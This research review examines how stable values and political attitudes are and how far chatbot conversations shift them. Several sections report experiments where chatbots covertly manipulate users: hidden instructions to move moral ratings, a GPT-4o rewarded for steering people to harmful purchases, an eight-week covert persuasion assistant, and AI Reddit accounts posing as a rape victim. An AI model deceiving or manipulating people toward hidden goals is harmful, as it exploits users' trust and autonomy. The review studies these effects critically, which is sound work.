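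So choosing permanently changes some preferences by a modest amount. In their review of this research, Kanwal and Tran note that this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. The choice blindness experiments fit this pattern, since people had little reason to care which of two strangers' faces they had picked.

### Dispositions that last

Broad dispositions are much steadier. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of their willingness to take risks, including questionnaires, reports of risky habits and laboratory gambles. Many of the measures shared a single factor, something like a general appetite for risk. When about a hundred participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones. Scores on the laboratory gambles were less stable, and they correlated weakly with one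 another and with the questionnaires. The questionnaire scores may be stable partly because people have a settled idea of themselves as cautious or daring, whether or not they behave that way.

Values are also fairly stable. The most common measure of them, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, arranges them in a circle. Neighboring values, such as power and achievement, tend to go together, while opposite ones, such as power and concern for others, conflict. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 adults in New Zealand for three years and found that people who held a value more strongly than others at the start mostly still did at the end. Anat Bardi and colleagues (2009) found that values shifted more in people who had gone through more major life events, and that when one value rose, those opposite it tended to fall.

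Tastes and values also change over longer periods. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that adolescents are especially drawn to novelty and peer approval, while older people care more about close relationships and emotional stability. Generations also differ in their values in large surveys, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributed to how secure people's lives were when they were young.

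Answers can be unstable even when the dispositions behind them last. Suppose that an answer is the sum of a lasting disposition and a momentary influence, and that both vary equally between people. Two answers from different occasions then correlate at 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. If researchers average answers from ten unrelated occasions, the variance of the momentary part falls to a tenth, and two such averages correlate at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. An anchoring experiment looks at a single answer, whereas Frey and colleagues' risk factor combines many. Even a long-lasting disposition therefore leaves plenty of room to influence a single purchase or vote.

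Small pushes average out across occasions only if the occasions are unrelated. Someone who discusses every decision with the same chatbot may get a similar emphasis each time, and then a small push in one direction wouldn't cancel out.

### Value priorities and self-descriptions after a chat

A chatbot can shift people's value priorities without being instructed to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city even though their partner liked living where they were. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of Schwartz's questionnaire, which describes people with various goals, and rated "how much like me" each person was on a scale from 1 to 6.

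Only the second dilemma involved AI. Participants in three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

Rahman and colleagues grouped Schwartz's values into four: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), conservation (CO) and self-transcendence (ST). The first two concern a person's own interests and the other two concern relations with others. Their main measure was

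personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) ÷ 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) ÷ 10

where the numbers reflect how many questions measured each group of values. They first subtracted each person's average rating from all of her scores, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3.

Between the first and second dilemmas, personal focus rose more in the AI groups than in the reading group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These differences equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 of the initial SD (0.837). Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement goals such as achievement and power. Adjusted scores for self-transcendence fell mainly because participants' ratings had risen across the whole questionnaire, not because people reported caring much less about others.

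After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the chat groups no longer differed significantly from the reading group (differences ranged from −0.06 to +0.08). The chat groups had fallen back by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the reading group had risen by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing came from the reading group. Still, the shift had mostly faded within a single session.

This looks like momentary activation, in which a conversation brings some values to mind without changing how much they matter to the person in general. It fits the long-run evidence on values, but it could still be important. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that the values a person has in mind while making a judgment best predict what she chooses. So even a ten-minute shift could affect whether someone accepts a job.

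The cause of the shift is less clear. The chat groups spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma and had to type replies, so some of the effect may come from thinking harder about it. How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot didn't predict how far they moved. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models lean toward the individualism of the Western societies that produce much of their training data, but they didn't test this. The size of the shift is not unusual, as a review they cite of 25 experiments that deliberately tried to change people's value priorities found small to medium effects. In one of these experiments, a 30-minute exercise still had a detectable effect four weeks later, so shifts in values don't always fade so quickly.

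A conversation can also affect how people describe themselves. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 American adults rate themselves on 20 traits, talk to GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, and rate themselves again. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, and half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. GPT-4o rated itself on the same traits 100 times, and Li and colleagues used the average ratings as a measure of its personality. They measured how far each person was from the chatbot by adding up the differences between their ratings on all 20 traits, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

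After personal conversations, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, an effect of 0.22 SD, or a little under 2 points per trait on a 100-point scale. After impersonal conversations, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues also report an effect of 0.51 SD for all 92 people together. This figure is larger because they divided the average change by the spread of the changes, which is much narrower than the spread of the distances.

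People who had personal conversations also became slightly more similar to one another. Most of them (33 of 46) said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Longer conversations were weakly correlated with larger shifts (0.25), but participants chose when to stop after the first five minutes.

A pleasant chat may have put participants in a better mood and led them to rate themselves more kindly, which is a simpler explanation than their taking on the chatbot's personality. Kinder self-ratings would generally be closer to GPT-4o's, because it gave itself high scores for good traits, such as 80 out of 100 for enthusiasm, and low scores for bad traits, such as 13 for crankiness. On average, participants lowered their ratings on all eight bad traits, which fits both explanations. The two explanations predict opposite changes on good traits where participants started above GPT-4o,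 because becoming more like the chatbot would mean rating oneself lower. Four traits had a clear gap of this kind. Participants' ratings fell slightly on loyalty and affection and rose slightly on generosity and organization, with no change larger than 2 points, so these traits don't show which explanation is right.

Li and colleagues argue that the difference between personal and impersonal topics rules out an effect of answering the questionnaire twice. But mood could still explain the difference, since talking about one's proudest moments may be more cheering than talking about city planning. They had no group that skipped the chat, and they took no later measurement. Of the AI results, this one is most likely to reflect only how people fill in questionnaires.

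### Chatbots with instructions to change people's minds

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a lasting effect of AI on moral views. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class and a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of these conversations, the chatbot discussed the act, with secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below 5. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

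Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, average ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings that it had tried to raise, which came from only 26 people, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Average ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed barely changed. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants were unaware of its purpose.

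The chatbot's effect is hard to isolate because it always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move there anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Someone who usually thinks an act deserves a 6 but gives it an 8 on the first day will probably rate it lower two weeks later, whatever the chatbot did.

Teng and colleagues checked for it by splitting the undiscussed acts into those with high and low initial ratings. Right after the conversations, only ratings of the discussed acts had changed, so the immediate effect seems to be real. But by the follow-up, high ratings of undiscussed acts had also fallen significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues read this as evidence that the effect lasted. The gap between discussed and undiscussed acts had also narrowed, though, so the chatbot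 caused less of the two-week change than the raw numbers suggest. The corresponding comparison for low ratings was not statistically significant.

The study's overall index of persuasion doesn't correct for regression to the mean. For discussed acts, any movement in the chatbot's intended direction counts as positive, so regression adds to the score. For undiscussed acts, rises count as positive and falls as negative, so regression largely cancels out. The effect sizes, some above 1 SD, are also hard to compare with those of other studies, because grouping ratings into high and low leaves an unusually narrow spread. A fairer test would have the chatbot push in a random direction, or would compare the two-week change for discussed and undiscussed acts that started with the same rating.

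These also probably weren't changes in values. The chatbot was instructed to bring up foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives to make ratings stricter, and situational pressure or missing information to make them more lenient. A participant who came to think that the manager had been under pressure from above might lower her rating without caring any less about fairness. Her belief about the case would have changed, much like the resident's belief about rents. If people's underlying values had changed, one might expect their ratings of how severely the person deserved to be punished to follow their ratings of immorality, but they didn't reliably do so.

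Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested chatbots with more harmful aims. They assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o and asked them to rate four options in each of three imaginary situations, before and after a conversation. Some people considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. In each situation, one option was good and the other three were bad in different ways, such as a tracker with a low price but an expensive subscription.

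The neutral version had instructions to help the user. A manipulative version earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the good one. The third version had the same aims, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three had access to the user's personality scores.

With purchases, people switched toward a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version, 59.6% with the version that had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative version and 35.8% for the neutral one, a gap of 27 points instead of 33.) With emotional problems, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The list of tactics made little difference to these rates, so a hidden goal was enough to shift people's choices. Most participants rated the manipulative versions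 as helpful. With purchases, though, some mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted (13% of those who used the manipulative version and 29% of those who used the one with the list of tactics).

These effects on decisions are large, but we can learn little from them about what people want. Each situation came with a ready-made request that listed a budget and requirements, so participants were judging which product suited an imaginary customer. If the chatbot convinced them that the subscription was a bargain, it changed their belief about the product without changing their taste in fitness trackers. The emotional problems come closer to preferences, since someone who switches from talking to a friend to avoiding them may have changed her mind about how she wants to treat people, though it could just as easily be about what would work. Participants had nothing at stake,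 and Sabour and colleagues didn't contact them again, so the results don't show whether anyone would have spent real money or still favored the bad option the next day.

### Real conversations

In experiments, researchers decide what the chatbot is trying to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers studied what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

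They illustrate the idea with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly convince her that the land is scrub. It could pressure her into the view that economic needs come before the environment, although she doesn't really believe this. Or it could write a public comment for her that misstates her position. Only the second case involves a change in what she values.

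A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. A conversation had severe potential to distort value judgments if the user systematically handed moral judgment over to the AI, for example by writing that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

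Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for value judgments and for actions were lower, but both were above 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

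When value judgments were at issue, the AI most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a user's partner toxic or narcissistic. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as whether they were in the wrong, and seldom pushed back. In the experiments with secret instructions, by contrast, researchers hid the chatbot's aim from participants, although some suspected it had one. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner wants to be influenced, and may have no settled view for it to distort. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. They think the harm depends on whether the resulting judgment fits the person's own values, so identifying it still requires a baseline for those values.

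Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, such as users who acted on a conspiracy theory that the AI had confirmed. In 0.018%, they found signs of distorted actions, such as users who sent a message the AI had written and then said it didn't sound like them. They found no cases of distorted value judgments, but they warn that this doesn't mean there were none. Their method could detect such a case only if the user recognized the problem and said so in the same conversation, and a person whose values have changed may see nothing to regret. Privacy rules also limited the analysis to single conversations, so they could not track whether anyone's values changed from month to month.

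## How far beliefs and political attitudes shift, and what AI conversation does to them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many Americans had no real opinion on major issues of the day, even though people hear about politics for years and often argue about it. If he was right, a chatbot that seems to change someone's mind about a policy may have given her her first opinion on it.

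### The dispute over non-attitudes

Converse used a survey of the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that a minority held a firm opinion and kept it, while the rest answered more or less at random, giving what he called non-attitudes.

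Christopher Achen (1975) reanalyzed the same interviews and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose all three correlations between interviews are 0.35. By the formula in the first section, the question's reliability is (0.35 × 0.35) ÷ 0.35 = 0.35, and the true stability of opinion is 0.35 ÷ 0.35 = 1. So the pattern Converse noticed also fits a public whose opinions never changed and a question that measured them badly. Achen blamed vague questions, partly because well-informed people gave answers nearly as noisy as everyone else's.

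Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) reduced the noise in survey answers by averaging many questions on the same broad area, such as the government's role in the economy. The more questions they averaged, the more stable people's views looked, until they were almost as stable as party identification. This is strong evidence that most people have lasting political leanings. But someone can lean steadily toward government intervention and still have no view on a particular housing bill, and a persuader may care only about the bill.

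John Zaller (1992) offered a third explanation, in which people hold many conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever are in mind. Suppose 77% of each person's considerations favor one side, and she answers from the first one she thinks of. If she is asked twice, her answers will agree with probability 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65, or 13 times in 20. This matches Converse's figure without anyone guessing or changing her mind. Zaller also split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. People who follow politics closely receive the most messages but reject those that conflict with their loyalties, while inattentive people would accept more but rarely hear them.

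The three accounts lead to different interpretations of a chatbot experiment. On Converse's account, many participants had no opinion to begin with. On Achen's, a shift in the group's average is a real shift in opinion, because random errors cancel out. On Zaller's, the chatbot has added considerations on one side, and its effect should fade as people think of other considerations.

Kiley and Vaisey used panel data to test whether changes in people's opinions last. Suppose someone rates a policy 4 in the first interview and 7 in the second. If she is actively updating her views, her third answer should be near 7, because the newer opinion has replaced the older one. If she has a settled disposition and her answers vary around it, the best guess for her third answer is about 5.5, regardless of which rating came first. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight the second answer deserved relative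 to the first, and overall the results were closer to the settled pattern. Active updating was more common for public behavior and prominent issues. Their data show what usually happens to opinions over several years, so they don't tell us how much a ten-minute argument could change them.

### What human persuaders achieve

Election campaigns argue with people, but this has little effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on door knocking, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in US general elections was zero. Campaigns that reached voters long before election day sometimes had an effect, but it faded. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) showed 49 presidential campaign ads to about 34,000 people and found that an ad changed ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points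 on a five-point scale.

Some conversations do better, such as deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about a voter's own experiences, listens without judging and shares stories in return. Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that ten-minute conversations like this in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In 2020 they reported further experiments with 6,869 voters. Arguments alone didn't change attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants, but conversations that also included an exchange of stories shifted them by 0.08 standard deviations, an effect that lasted at least four months.

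Coppock (2022) showed that people of different parties, ages and levels of education usually respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by similar amounts. Partisans can therefore all be open to persuasion and still stay far apart. Researchers used to worry that arguments could backfire. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) found that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire they could reproduce.

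### What makes chatbots persuasive

The largest experiments on political persuasion by AI also found that information matters most. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average, those who talked with the persuasive chatbots moved 9.4 points further than a control group. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5.

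The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted attitudes by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to use deep canvassing, or to reframe the issue in terms of the person's moral values, produced smaller shifts than the simple instruction. That seems to conflict with Broockman and Kalla's results, although they studied prejudice more than policy, and a chatbot has no experiences to exchange. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

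Personalization added only 0.43 points. Some models were given a participant's initial rating and reasons for it, and others were also trained on details such as age, gender and party, but no method added more than 1 point. Coppock's findings suggest that different kinds of people respond similarly to the same arguments, which could explain why tailoring arguments to each person adds little.

Post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text, had a larger effect. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, so an organization wouldn't need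 a leading model to run a persuasive chatbot.

The most persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the link is that a model producing a great many facts runs out of true ones.

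Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by around 10 points. All of these shifts are larger than the usual effects of video ads, and about a third of the chatbots' effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

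Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, which may be why they moved least. Zaller's account predicts this, because ten minutes of new considerations should have little effect on people who already hold many. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Chatbots against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several kinds of human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Participants discussed one of ten British policies, which the debaters had chosen, by text for about 14 minutes. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

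| Persuader | Shift beyond the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used about 54% more checkable claims, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

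Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness among both humans and AI systems. The experiments don't show why. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

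People may also argue back less against a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to the same kind of language model, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. This could have helped the AI against the debaters only if participants guessed it was an AI.

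Most of the effect had disappeared five to ten months later, when 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found 36% to 42% of the effect left after one month. Participants seem to have moved most of the way back to their original views, as Zaller's account and the idea of settled dispositions would both predict. The remaining 1.9 points are still hard to attribute to politeness or to whatever was on people's minds that day.

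In a separate experiment, participants who had talked to an AI about Save the Children gave the charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

### Conspiracy theories and the truth constraint

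Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This may be because people who have learned why a claim is false can recall the reason when the claim comes up again.

AI conversations also reduce belief in conspiracy theories so new that little established evidence exists against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments run after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and after the assassination of Charlie Kirk. In both, a conversation reduced belief in a cover-up by about 7 points out of 100. It also did better than a list of information, by 3.2 points in the Trump experiment (just short of statistical significance)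 and 5.9 in the Kirk experiment. So at least part of the effect comes from the conversation, not only the facts.

The same method can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average belief started at about 55 out of 100, rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the first in both directions. Because participants started near the middle of the scale and moved both ways, regression to the mean can't explain the result.

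Large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it, which the averages don't show. Belief moved at least 40 points in the chatbot's direction for 16% of participants who heard the case against their theory, but for only 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false beliefs were also easy to correct straight away. After a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

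In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one raised it by only 4.6, compared with 11.9 for ordinary GPT-4o without the instruction. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o didn't make the case for the theory. It often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the usual size.

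GPT-4o could still mislead people under this constraint by choosing true facts that supported a false conclusion and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find little to object to. A propagandist could also leave the instruction out. A final experiment suggests that developers can build in a stronger safeguard. When told to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

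### Writing assistants with opinions

An AI system can influence opinions without holding a conversation about them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to suggest text favoring one side as they wrote. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side, and in a later survey their own views had also moved toward it.

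In two further experiments, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about issues such as standardized testing and the death penalty. Biased autocomplete suggestions again shifted participants' attitudes, and by more than reading the same arguments in a list did. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift.

This may be partly because people come to believe what they have written, much as the Swedish participants in the choice blindness experiments shifted further when they had to defend answers they hadn't given. A writing assistant also doesn't have to interest users in a topic, as a persuasive chatbot does, because they have already chosen it and are paying attention to it. But participants in the writing-assistant experiments didn't choose their topics, so the results don't show how often people ordinarily write about issues on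 which someone wants to influence them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot could change people's minds in everyday use. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and image features. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting to know it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

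In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. It was told to mention UBI briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same assistant without these instructions. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while participants in the other two groups had a chatbot conversation about autumn.

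Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. American politicians rarely discuss it, and it has supporters in both parties. It also relates to everyday subjects like jobs and money, which gave the assistant more chances to bring it up than abortion or immigration would have.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. If the question about paying every adult $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure, the covert persuasion would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069) and was not detectable in any of the seven weekly surveys.

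The assistant had few chances to argue its position on UBI, which it raised in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations overall. After five weeks, it had mentioned UBI to only a third of the group. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggestions for conversations about money, which brought the figure up to 60%.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.068 SD on the people it reached, still less than a fifth of 0.36. Timing probably explains some of the rest, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert mention might have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before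 the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. The remaining gap may reflect how much the chatbot said. Its sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Taken at face value, the tenfold gap is the product of three factors: about 2 for exposure, 2 for timing and 2.6 for everything else, including the amount said. The last two estimates are rough because people who talked about money the day before the survey may differ from others. More exposure didn't clearly increase the shift, since the third of participants whose earlier conversations gave the most openings to bring up UBI heard roughly twice as many arguments as the bottom third but moved no further.

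Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and secretly instructed it to take a positive view with half of them. Those participants' attitudes shifted by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of the shift remained three weeks later. Secret instructions can therefore shift attitudes reasonably well if the user discusses the topic at length.

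The experiment mostly measures how much opportunity the AI had to persuade people. Opinions on UBI in this sample were easy to move in the open conversation, at least for a few minutes, so the small covert effect can't mean that they were firm. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 shift lasted.

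The covert effect also didn't vary with the strength of people's initial attitudes. If Converse is right, people without a real opinion should move more. But the researchers measured strength as distance from the middle of the scale, and someone can be firmly neutral or pick "strongly agree" without much thought. An overall effect of 0.034 is also too small to compare reliably between subgroups. The open conversation seemed to move people with more extreme views less, but that result depended on how the researchers analyzed the data.

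Even though the instructions called for restraint, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would shift opinions more but might lose customers.

### Beliefs or preferences

The conspiracy experiments clearly changed beliefs. The policy experiments are harder to interpret because they measured attitudes, which can shift when people change either their beliefs or how much weight they give each consideration, as in the housing example.

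Most of the evidence suggests that the models changed people's beliefs rather than the weight they gave to different considerations. Models were most persuasive when they supplied facts and less persuasive when they appealed to moral values, and the number of checkable claims predicted the size of the shift. But a long list of claims on one side can also affect the weights. After a chatbot has made 37 claims about housing costs and none about noise, a resident may give rents more weight because they are on her mind. Both kinds of change would fade, one as she forgets the facts and the other as she starts thinking about noise again, so we can't tell from the decline to 1.9 points which kind occurred.

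For their main results, Velez and colleagues averaged answers to the UBI survey's three questions, which hides differences that could suggest whether people's values changed. One question asked about a specific payment of $1,500 a month, while another asked whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough to live on, whether or not they work. An argument about costs should mainly affect answers to the first, while a change in values should also affect answers to the second.

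Talking to a chatbot sometimes changed people's behavior without changing their beliefs. In the last of Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would publish it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. The three models that agreed to argue for the theory raised that proportion by only 4 to 9 points, although they changed private beliefs about as much in both directions. Even people whose beliefs hadn't moved toward the chatbot's position became less inclined to spread the theory. Perhaps the conversation made them care more about being wrong in public, which would be a change in preference, or reminded them that they already cared.

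None of these studies shows a lasting change in how much weight people give to the things they value. Researchers could look for one by measuring beliefs and weights separately, right after the conversation and again months later. They could also ask about a decision to which the chatbot's facts are irrelevant. After a conversation about rents, for example, they could ask about a late-night bar.

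### The missing effect in the real world

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that these laboratory results have not carried over to politics. The paper cites the US midterm elections of November 2026, when campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied. Foreign influence operations have also had little success, and none of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached real audiences to any significant extent.

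The comparison with the polls is the weakest part of this argument. AI-made ads are fixed messages, which were less persuasive than conversation in the experiments. And because an election has no control group, we can't tell whether Republicans would have lost by more without the ads. The low reply rate is much better evidence. Suppose a campaign texts 10,000 voters, 170 reply, and all of them move as much as the people who openly discussed UBI. About 36 would switch sides. If a third of the effect lasted until election day, 12 would remain, and voters would probably be harder to persuade about a well-known candidate than about UBI. Chatbots could therefore be very persuasive and still have almost no visible effect on the result.

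Simon similarly argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach voters, however cheap the conversation is.

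The best counterexample is a covert experiment on Reddit. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post opinions for others to challenge. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of human users did. Some posed as people such as a rape victim or a trauma counselor. The users hadn't agreed to take part and weren't in a laboratory, so AI persuasion does work outside one. But they had asked strangers to argue with them, which removes the obstacle that Tadepalli considers most important. Linch also suspects that AI persuasion has had less effect in the world than the experiments suggest.

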